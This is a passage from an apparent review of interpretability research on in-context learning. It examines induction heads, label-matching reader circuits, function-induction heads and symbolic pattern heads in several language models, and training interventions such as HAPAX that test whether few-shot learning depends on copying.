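Removing only the suppressing heads improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule type, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the task was hard for these models. The largest gain raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, when guessing would give 50%. The heads' roles also depended on the task, since one group of suppressing heads supported correct answers when the model had to name opposites.

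Studies that remove only attention heads can also miss the role of the MLPs. In *Reading Without a Reader* (July 2026), Saldaña Ulloa tested small models on a copying task. Removing the top induction head clearly hurt OPT-125M and two Pythia models more than removing random heads did, but the effect was weak in GPT-2 models. Removing the whole MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

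An MLP in that model has about 16 times as many weights as a single head, and zeroing it may disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to copying. The comparison therefore does not show that the MLP performs the copying, but it does mean that a large effect from removing an induction head is not evidence that attention performs most of it.

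## Tracing whole circuits for few-shot tasks

Removing a head can show that a few-shot answer depends on it, but not what the head reads, what it writes, or which later components use its output. To explain a whole circuit, researchers have to identify these links and test them. They should work out what information each position holds at each stage, and show that changing this information changes the answer in the expected way. They should also test whether the circuit is sufficient by keeping its components, replacing the outputs of the others, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. An accurate list of important heads can fail this test if those heads depend on something missing from the list.

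In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give an unusually detailed account of this kind for sentence classification with invented labels. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters and no instruction training.

### One prompt, step by step

In one of their prompts, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" has the label "foo". After up to twelve such demonstrations comes the new sentence "I would not go back to that place", and the model answers "bar". Nothing in pretraining connects "bar" with bad meals, so the connection has to come from the prompt. In Gao and Gao's account, the model makes it in five steps:

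1. Heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, here pleasant or unpleasant, to the label that follows it. The label's position then holds both the label and the class.
2. At the last position, other heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. Heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend from the last position to labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
4. A signal that some label has occurred more than once makes the readers do this. Without it, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt.
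5. A further group of heads lowers the logit of the most recent label.

This is an induction circuit that matches classes instead of tokens. The position of "bar" encodes that it follows an unpleasant sentence, much as the position of "pen" encoded that it came after "foil" in the two-layer models.

Gao and Gao tested the steps by moving activations from one prompt to another that differed in only one respect, such as one sentence. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

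### What a label position stores

To find where the model stores the label, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt without changing the sentences. In Qwen, this lowered the margin of the original answer by 7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label positions in every layer reproduced the whole effect, but it would do so in any transformer, even one with random weights. The two prompts differ only at those positions, so replacing everything that other positions read from them turns one run into the other. Patching only some layers, or only keys or values, is more informative. The values in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect. The readers get the label from the values they copy rather than the keys they match. In the eight readers with the sharpest attention, the values carried 2.16 nats of the effect, while the keys moved the margin by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction.

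In a second experiment, the researchers kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats in Qwen. They report that the keys stored at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of the drop, but their table of effects lists the same patch as keys and values together. The separate figures for the eight sharpest readers are therefore clearer evidence of the keys' role. The readers' keys accounted for 0.55 nats of the drop, while their values raised the margin by 0.10 nats.

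As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats, so the large drop came from changing the class rather than the wording. Changing a class had much smaller effects in the other two models, 0.23 nats in Llama and 0.33 in SmolLM3.

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class to the label positions. Together they account for 64–92% of the effect, but no single head accounts for more than 5%, and removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. The evidence that these particular heads write the class is therefore weaker than the evidence that the label positions contain it.

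Some rules, such as those about the third letter of a word, never work in such prompts. Gao and Gao found that, at the last position, the models have no linear representation of the classes these rules depend on. When they added a class by hand to the matching labels and to the last position, accuracy on one such task rose from 50% to 71%. The later steps can therefore use a class that the model fails to compute itself.

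### Finding the matching labels

In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write much of the information about the new sentence's class. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class changed the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching only these two heads' outputs changed it by 0.53 nats, compared with less than 0.05 for random pairs of heads from the same layers. In the other two models, this step is spread over more heads.

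About ninety readers then compare this class with the stored ones. If a reader gives every matching label the same score, the share of its attention on matching labels should be

$$m = \frac{n_m e^{L}}{n_m e^{L} + (N - n_m) + c},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt, $n_m$ the number that match, and $L$ the score of a matching label when the others score 0. The constant $c$ covers all remaining positions, including the first token. With $L = 2$, $c = 20$ and six matches among twelve labels, the share is 63%.

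Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. A margin of 0.1 is lenient for heads that have only a few hundredths of their attention on labels. Predicting the share on prompts with a single label per class was a harder test, and the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

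The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13. In the example above, the formula predicts that going from six matches out of twelve to nine out of eighteen raises the share from 63% to 70%. But for one of Qwen's readers, the measured share was 18% with six matching labels and 19% with nine. For reasons Gao and Gao can't yet explain, each reader seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so extra demonstrations only spread it over more of them.

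To test whether the readers matter, they selected twenty using one set of prompts and removed them on a new set. The margin fell by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, so no individual reader was necessary.

### The repetition signal

Readers with nothing to copy attend mostly to the first token, as the induction heads in the two-layer model do. This changes when labels repeat. The model gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, but 60–80% of the time with two and 96% with six.

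In Qwen, sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Later heads average the result over the label positions and write it at the last position, where it forms a single direction in the residual stream. Prompts with repeated labels had a value of about 18 along this direction, and matching prompts without repetition had about −21. Removing the sixteen heads lowered the value for repeated labels to about zero, while removing random heads changed it by at most 0.7. But in a later experiment in the same paper, removing the sixteen heads lowered the value only to 13, so it is unclear how much of the signal they supply.

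To see what the signal does, Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts with no repeated labels. In three readers, the attention score of the first token fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to that of a matching label. Random directions of the same length changed this difference by at most 0.2. When they removed the direction only from the vectors that twenty readers use to compute their queries, a quarter to a third of the improvement in the margin disappeared. They have not identified the routes that produce the rest of the effect.

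The signal works differently in the other models. Llama gave a label in 67% of prompts without repetition, compared with 10% for Qwen. Qwen was the only model in which removing the repetition-detecting heads changed the answers as the account predicts.

Experiments with small transformers suggest why such a signal develops. Gao and Gao trained models with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. When the demonstrations always determined the right answer, no repetition signal formed. They then made the answer unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, and the signal formed in all four models that learned the task. Ordinary text may have a similar effect, because it seldom contains demonstrations and copying an earlier label would usually be a mistake.

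### From the readers to the answer

The reader heads attend more to recent labels, and 24 other heads in Qwen counteract this by making the latest label less probable. Removing these 24 heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, so on average they make the correct label less probable. Without them, however, the model is biased towards the latest label.

In Qwen, most of what the readers write reaches the logits indirectly. The average margin with twelve demonstrations was 0.68 nats, and direct logit attribution assigns 0.66 of it to attention in the last six layers and only 0.14 to the layers with most of the readers. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs on a prompt that differed in class, which reproduced 60% of the difference between the two prompts. When they also held the inputs to the last six layers fixed, only about a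 third of that effect remained. In Llama, holding the inputs to the last layers fixed didn't reduce the effect, so its readers seem to act on the logits without going through those layers.

### Do the named heads suffice?

For the sufficiency test in Qwen, Gao and Gao kept the named heads at the last position and gave every other head there its output from another prompt with the same pair of labels. The first set had 79 heads, about 7% of the model's 1,152. They later added 110 heads that they had found using ordinary words as labels. This table gives the resulting margins in nats:

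| Heads kept at the last position | Labels like "zorp" and "quil" | Labels like "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| About 79 random heads | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

The 79 heads do much better than a random set but preserve only about half of the margin. The 189 heads produce more than twice the intact model's margin, because the heads left out reduce the margin on balance. This larger set is enough to choose the right label, but it doesn't reproduce the model's confidence. The test also covers only the last position. Everything at the label positions ran as in the intact model, so the test doesn't show that the named heads could store the classes by themselves.

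The choice of replacement matters here too. When Gao and Gao used average outputs on ordinary text as the replacement, the 67-head predecessor of the 79-head circuit did no better than a random set of heads.

With meaningful labels, part of the answer comes from outside the circuit. Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats when the labels "animal" and "food" had their normal meanings, and 0.35 when the demonstrations swapped them. Half the sum of these figures, about 2.87, measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.52, measures the influence of word meaning. The 189 heads preserved almost all of the demonstrations' influence, but the influence of word meaning depends much more on MLPs that the account doesn't include.

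### Failed predictions and scope

Besides the failure on longer prompts, several other predictions were wrong or weakly supported. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the suppressing heads, but the heads' effect was smaller after this training (1.32 nats) than after training on prompts with few demonstrations (1.44 nats). They also predicted that removing the seven late heads that contributed most directly to the logits would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, with an interval that included zero.

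Another experiment complicates their explanation of why there are so many readers. They argue that no head can write enough by itself, since none contributes more than 0.2 nats directly. But when they removed seventeen readers, the margin fell 0.89 nats below normal, and multiplying the output of the other three by four still left it 0.46 below. The seventeen must therefore supply something that the other three lack.

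The account covers only classifying short sentences into two classes, with up to twelve demonstrations. This task is extractive, because the answer is always a label from the prompt. Most tests used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and some used models ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion.

Gao and Gao found no step that resembles gradient descent. Their result still partly resembles the linear construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which one gradient step is also a weighted sum of the demonstrated answers. But the readers match on a class the model already represents, and nothing in the experiments indicates that they improve an estimate over several steps.

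### Demonstrations that inform one another

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, including naming capitals. They cut connections between positions in the prompt rather than removing attention heads. To cut a connection, they replaced the keys and values that one position reads from another, in every layer and head, with those from a prompt of random words.

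They began with a simple circuit in which each demonstration's output reads only its own input, and the last position reads all the outputs and the new input. On some tasks this was nearly enough. On others, the demonstrations also had to exchange information, so the researchers added routes between the inputs, the outputs or both. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Full model | Demonstrations separate | Chosen circuit |
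|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalise a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

Bakalova and colleagues chose each circuit using some of the same accuracies, which may inflate the figures in the last column. But the chosen circuits also reached at least 90% of full accuracy in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. In the largest model, separate demonstrations were almost sufficient for capitals, at 80% compared with 89%, but not for capitalisation, at 34% compared with 100%.

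To find out what the routes carry, the researchers replaced the demonstrations along one route and left the other routes unchanged. Accuracy did not drop when the last position received information from the outputs of different demonstrations of the same task. In four of the tasks, the model failed when the replacements broke the relation, for example by pairing France with London. In the athlete task, even wrong pairs were enough if the words were of the right types. The routes between demonstrations mostly carry the type of the input or output words, such as cities, and sometimes also the task.

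The exchange between demonstrations matters more when some are ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same form in the past tense, so they fit both the past-tense task and copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model was 95% accurate, but the circuit that kept demonstrations separate was only 56% accurate. A larger circuit reached 90%. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the activations its last position received from the three unambiguous demonstrations with those from a prompt that had no ambiguous ones, accuracy fell to 46%. The unambiguous demonstrations must therefore carry extra information when ambiguous ones are present, perhaps a stronger signal for the past tense.

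Bakalova and colleagues' results differ most clearly from those of Gao and Gao on matching. When they replaced the keys or queries that determine attention from the last position to the outputs with those from other prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed on any task. In these experiments, the last position combined information about the rule from all the demonstrations and did not need to favour those similar to the new input. The heads that combined this information included most of the function-vector heads.

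### Adding one to a sum

A rule can also modify an answer that the model would otherwise give. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) used prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the demonstrations imply the answer 7. With sixteen demonstrations, Gemma-2 9B was right 86% of the time. To trace the computation, the researchers took activations from ordinary sums, inserted them as the model processed these prompts, and let the change reach only selected later components.

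Ye and colleagues found three groups of heads. Eight previous-token heads attend from each demonstrated answer to the equals sign before it, where the model has already computed the ordinary answer. They propose that these heads record the difference between the expected 2 and the actual 3. At the final equals sign, six function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers and write an instruction to add one. Four heads in the last two layers then help determine the output.

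Replacing the outputs of the six function-induction heads with those from ordinary addition lowered accuracy from 86% to 0%, and the model answered every problem as a normal sum. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Each function-induction head seems to contribute only part of the rule. For an input $x$, one raised the logit of $x+1$, while another raised the logits of all digits greater than $x$. Together with three weaker heads, they increased the logit of $x+1$ in prompts where the task was only to repeat a number.

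The sufficiency test gave a less impressive result. Ye and colleagues measured by how much the logit of the ordinary answer exceeded that of the answer plus one. The difference was 7.17 after normal demonstrations and −1.26 after off-by-one demonstrations. With only the circuit active, it was 0.56, so the circuit recovered

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 + 1.26} = 78.4\%$$

of the change. But 0.56 is still positive, which means that on average the circuit alone preferred the ordinary answer. It accounts for most of the effect of the demonstrations without reproducing the final choice.

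The six heads also contributed when the model had to add two, shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer or use a simple cipher. They helped with addition in base 8 as well, but the model often failed to change the decimal answer when it should have. It was better at applying a constant shift than one that depends on whether a digit carries over.

In Llama-2 7B, the function-induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads were all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that both kinds of head do a similar job, and that function induction happens later because the model has to compute the sum first.

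### Repeating a pattern

The fourth account concerns the ABA and ABB rules that also appeared in the function-vector experiments. After "pen cup pen, foil door foil, cloud window", for example, the next word should be "cloud". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, identified three stages in Llama3-70B:

- Symbol abstraction heads attend from the third item to the item it repeats, and write that item's place in the pattern instead of the word itself.
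- Symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the earlier third items and predict which place comes next.
- Retrieval heads find the word in that place in the unfinished example and copy it.

To separate the effect of a word's position from that of the word itself, Yang and colleagues compared pairs such as "pen cup pen" and "cup pen pen". Both end in "pen", but it repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. They located the first two stages by patching between such prompts, and the third by swapping the words of the unfinished example.

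*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests whether these stages can carry the rule from one prompt to another. With one ABA demonstration, Gemma 2 2B was right 17% of the time. Inserting the outputs of all three stages from a prompt with ten demonstrations raised this to 88%, compared with 67% for the retrieval heads alone and 9% for random heads. The retrieval heads may have transferred the answer rather than the rule, but the symbolic induction heads also worked when the two prompts shared no words. In Llama 3.1-8B, inserting their outputs raised accuracy from 60% to 83% whether or not the words matched. In Gemma, the effect was about a third smaller with different words.

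The paper concludes that demonstrations amplify a circuit that already exists. This must be true in one sense, because the weights don't change. It is more informative that mostly the same heads were important with one demonstration as with ten, although their effects grew by up to eight times. Small transformers trained from scratch can develop symbol abstraction heads too, according to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026).

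### Different tasks or different mechanisms

All four accounts have the basic layout of an induction circuit. Information about the first part of a demonstration moves to its answer, and the last position then attends to the answers. They differ in what the answer position stores and where the output comes from:

| Account | Stored at each answer | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Gao | the label and the class of its sentence | a label in a matching demonstration |
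| Bakalova and colleagues | the relation, or the types of word | usually the new input and the relation |
| Ye and colleagues | the difference from the expected answer | the new sum, changed by the rule |
| Yang and colleagues | which earlier place the item repeats | a word in the unfinished example |

Differences between the tasks explain much of this variation. In two-class labelling, about half the demonstrations have a label that is wrong for the new sentence, so the model has to select among them. In the capital-naming task, every demonstration follows the same relation and none contains the answer, so there is little reason to prefer one over another. Bakalova and colleagues suspected that classification might use a different circuit from tasks with more varied inputs.

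Some heads take part in more than one of these circuits. In Qwen3-4B, head 0 in layer 28, head 11 in layer 29 and head 30 in layer 24 are among the five strongest readers in Gao and Gao's tests with ordinary words as labels. The same three are also among the main retrieval heads in the study of ABA and ABB patterns. Both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, so the two circuits may share the heads that copy and differ in their earlier stages.

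Differences in method could explain part of the disagreement about matching. Gao and Gao measured changes in log-probability, while Bakalova and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 prompts per task. Accuracy can stay the same even if attention to similar demonstrations makes the correct answer more probable. The studies also used different models. None of them ran both kinds of task in one model with the same patches and measure. Doing so would separate the effect of the task from these differences.

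## Changing the training to test what in-context learning depends on

The circuits traced so far all come from models that had finished training. Removing a head from such a model can show that the model uses the head to answer few-shot prompts, but not that it needed the head to learn the task. An induction head might help function-vector heads develop and then become unimportant, so removing it after training would have no effect. Conversely, removing a head can do a lot of damage because other components came to rely on it during training, even though a model that never had the head might have learned the task another way.

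### What ablation of a finished model leaves open

Singh and colleagues studied two-layer transformers with eight heads in the second layer. Removing any one of these heads after training had little effect, and removing even the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only 1%. Yet with only that head left on in the second layer, the model could still reach 98% accuracy. They then trained new models with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each reached near-perfect accuracy, but the sudden drop in loss came later than with all eight heads. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it, which ablating a finished model could not have shown.

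Some components are leftovers from early training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of output. These neurons once seemed promising for interpreting models, but researchers later found that they lower performance.

In other cases, an ability really does depend on an earlier mechanism. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Early in training, some of its heads abruptly begin to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the object of a verb. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test the connection, the researchers added a term to the loss:

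$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the words in each pair. A positive $\lambda$ therefore discourages attention between connected words. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur.

The penalty stayed on until the end of training, so this result doesn't show whether the model needed the attention pattern to learn grammar, to use it, or both. The opposite result would be easier to interpret, because if an ability develops without a mechanism, the mechanism isn't necessary for learning or using it.

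### A loss that leaves out copying

Şahin and colleagues ran such a test for induction. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained one model with 1 billion parameters in the normal way and another on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but left some tokens out of the second model's loss. This removes the reward for learning induction, whereas the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues made induction easier to learn.

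The method leaves out a token if it and the token before it have already occurred together in the same context. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", this applies only to the second "cat", because "the cat" has occurred before. The later occurrences of "the" still count, since "saw the" and "and the" are new pairs. In symbols, the set of omitted positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\},$$

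and the loss is the average over all other positions. The model still reads the omitted tokens, which made up 31.7% of the training data.

Under this rule, HAPAX stops rewarding induction and also trains the model to avoid it. Wherever a token still counts, copying what followed the current token earlier is always wrong, because the rule would have left out any position where it was right. For example, when the next token is "dog", the current token is "the", so an induction head would promote "cat". When the next token is "ran", it would promote "saw".

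Copying did become much weaker. In one test, each model received 25 random tokens, followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. HAPAX lowered accuracy on this task by 66%. Accuracy also fell on extractive few-shot tasks. For example, when the task was to repeat the first of three words, accuracy was 94.9% after normal training and 19.1% with HAPAX.

Leaving out nearly a third of the tokens could weaken a model whichever tokens they were. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of omitted positions in each context, but chose them at random. After 5,000 steps, the results were as follows:

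| Training | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on held-out text, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random omissions | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

So the choice of positions caused the loss of copying, and it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. A difference of 1.09 nats means that, on a geometric average, the HAPAX model gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the normal model did.

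The researchers had first tried to suppress induction heads directly. They added a penalty on prefix-matching attention in the training text, which lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and could still copy. They also reset the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3, which led a smaller model to form three times as many induction heads as usual. As long as copying lowers the loss, models tend to learn some way to do it. These failures also show that a model with low prefix-matching scores may still be able to copy.

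### Abstractive tasks

If abstractive learning depended on strong copying, it should have suffered too. Şahin and colleagues compared the two models on their 34 abstractive tasks, with ordinary prompts and with the correct answer kept out of the demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Type of task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
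| Letters and capitalisation | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole passages | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the averages were nearly equal. HAPAX did significantly better on 13 tasks, and the normally trained model on 9. When the demonstrations didn't contain the answer, the difference was significant on 28 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 26 of them. Although HAPAX was bad at copying, it was also better at naming capitals, the task that requires "Cairo", scoring 42.3% against 29.6% on ordinary prompts.

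When the answer is kept out of the prompt, every answer in the demonstrations is wrong for the new case. This can favor HAPAX models because they are trained not to repeat what followed the same token before, so the last two columns don't show that HAPAX makes models better at learning from demonstrations. On judging the sentiment of a text, which has very few possible labels, the HAPAX model scored 17.4% with ordinary prompts and 36.8% when the right label was missing, while the normal model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The models' tendencies to repeat or avoid the labels in the prompt probably explain much of this reversal.

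Translation and the tasks on word forms and meanings are a fairer comparison, because keeping the answer out of the context hardly changed either model's score. HAPAX scored higher on both, though being less likely to copy wrong answers may have helped there too. The safest conclusion is that HAPAX retained abstractive ability despite losing much of its ability to copy.

With the answer kept out of the prompt, the two models' accuracies began to rise at about the same point in training. In two more pairs of runs with different random seeds, both kinds of model stayed below 3% accuracy until step 3,000 and then improved together.

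Şahin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% and the normally trained model 23.0%. With the answer kept out, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%. On capitals, the larger HAPAX model scored 61.4% against 48.7%.

A stricter variant gave a less favourable result. The tokens for "National" with and without a leading space are different but have very similar embeddings, so a model could still learn some copying from such near-repetitions. The researchers therefore trained another 1-billion-parameter model that treated two tokens as equal if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.3. This excluded 52.5% of positions from the loss and lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%.

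Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the answer kept out of the prompt, both below normal training. Accuracy on capitals was 29.1%, almost the same as after normal training, and on translation it rose to 7.9%, but on sentiment it fell to zero. This model learned from less than half of the tokens, and no control model was trained with as many tokens omitted at random, so the lower average could come from the loss of copying or from reduced training signal.

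### What happened to the token-loss difference

The token-loss difference responded very differently from abstractive accuracy. In the two runs with other seeds, it peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps of normal training and then stayed at about 0.42. With HAPAX, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so the model predicted worse at position 500 than at position 50. This is probably because repeated pairs are more common later in a text, where the HAPAX model has learned to expect something new.

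Şahin and colleagues then restricted the measure to text where copying could not supply the correct token at either position. The abrupt rise during normal training disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. So the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed consists mostly of better copying. This supports their explanation of the token-loss difference but weakens the suggestion that the same event makes other kinds of in-context learning possible.

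### How much induction remained

HAPAX reduced the number of induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually. An induction head also normally raises the probability of the token it attends to, but six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model lowered it, compared with two in the normal model.

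Some of this attention may exist before training. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which carried information about previous tokens, from a partly trained model and inserted it into a network with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of normal training. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the parts of a split word, so training can favor them even when copying doesn't help.

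The remaining heads limit the conclusion, because even a weak mechanism may help another one develop. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, grammatical ability appeared before the related attention pattern had reached full strength. The HAPAX results are evidence that abstractive learning doesn't need many strong induction heads or their sudden appearance, but they don't rule out a role for a few weak ones.

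HAPAX also tests Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads. Function-vector heads still formed, and removing them still lowered accuracy on abstractive tasks. Strong induction is therefore probably not a necessary stage in their formation, though some induction heads may still turn into function-vector heads in normal training.

Induction on whole words is another possibility. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which attend to the ends of words made of several tokens and copy each word as a unit. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. With ordinary induction heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept induction heads developed about as well with HAPAX as with ordinary training. The experiment therefore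 separates abstractive learning from the copying of tokens, but not from every kind of matching and copying.

An ablation by Şahin and colleagues shows why changing the training was necessary. Removing two previous-token heads from the normal model reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but the HAPAX model lost much less accuracy when the researchers removed its own previous-token heads. Normal training had made the model depend on a few heads that a model trained differently could largely do without. Ablating only the normal model would have suggested that few-shot learning itself depends on those heads.

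The evidence is also limited because the main results come from one seed per condition, and the additional runs used different hardware and numerical precision. The random-omission control stopped after 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, so it explains the loss of copying better than the final abstractive scores. Those scores were also low, with the normal model finding the right antonym 0.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 2.2%, so they give little evidence of how larger versions of either model would learn the task. Copying could still matter for abilities that only much larger models have.

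### Models that grow or reuse their layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) describes training changes that made models rely more on induction heads. The main experiment compares three models that each apply 36 layers to a text and that trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

The ordinary model had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model began with four, and at intervals the researchers duplicated the middle four until it had 36. For example, when the model had eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, the next step produced the sequence

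$$0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7.$$

The copies started with the same weights and then trained independently. The looped model had 28 separate layers and ran the middle eight twice.

On GSM8K math problems, the grown model's lead over the ordinary model increased with more demonstrations, reaching about 7 percentage points with eight, while the looped model's lead shrank. The grown model also did better on average on five multiple-choice tasks and three tasks that required a written answer. The looped model's advantage was mostly on the written-answer tasks.

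Both models also had a larger token-loss difference, but partly because they were worse at predicting early tokens. The grown model caught up with the ordinary one around position 1,000 and was better after that. The looped model, which has fewer parameters, still had a higher loss than the ordinary one at the end of the 4,096-token context.

Duplicating layers also duplicates the heads inside them. The researchers took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the finished grown model and traced each back through the copying. All 12 came from just four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of these already had high scores before the first duplication, and ten of the final 12 came from them. Strong induction heads therefore recur at regular intervals through the layers, which they do not do in the ordinary model. In the looped model, they recur each time the shared layers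 run.

Function-vector heads recurred in a similar way but developed later. The 12 strongest came from eight original heads. Six of the 12 came from two of those originals, which were in a different layer from the two early induction heads. So at least half of the strongest function-vector heads in this model are not copies of its two main induction heads.

In the earlier ablations, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for few-shot answers than the ordinary model did, but function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads in all three.

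The study doesn't show that copied induction heads caused the better few-shot results. Growing a model changes its heads, but it also changes its depth for most of training, and each language model was trained only once. In a smaller experiment on classifying images of handwritten characters, the researchers compared learning from context with memorising the labels. The grown model started with four layers, and it did about as well on both tasks as an ordinary four-layer model. Starting with few layers may therefore matter more than copying them.

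These results need not conflict with HAPAX, because they concern different tasks. The few-shot score in the ablations is an average over 19 tasks, and in several of them a model can copy the answer from the prompt. One is to repeat the first of five words, and HAPAX lowered accuracy on it from 95.6% to 17.1%. Another, with only four possible answers, is to name a musician's instrument, and accuracy on it fell from 23.9% to 1.4% with ordinary prompts. In both studies, weakening induction hurts tasks in which copying helps.

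A model that uses its induction heads could still learn abstractive tasks without strong ones. To test whether growing and looping make abstractive learning itself depend more on induction, researchers would need to repeat the ablations, score the abstractive tasks separately, and keep the correct answers out of the demonstrations.
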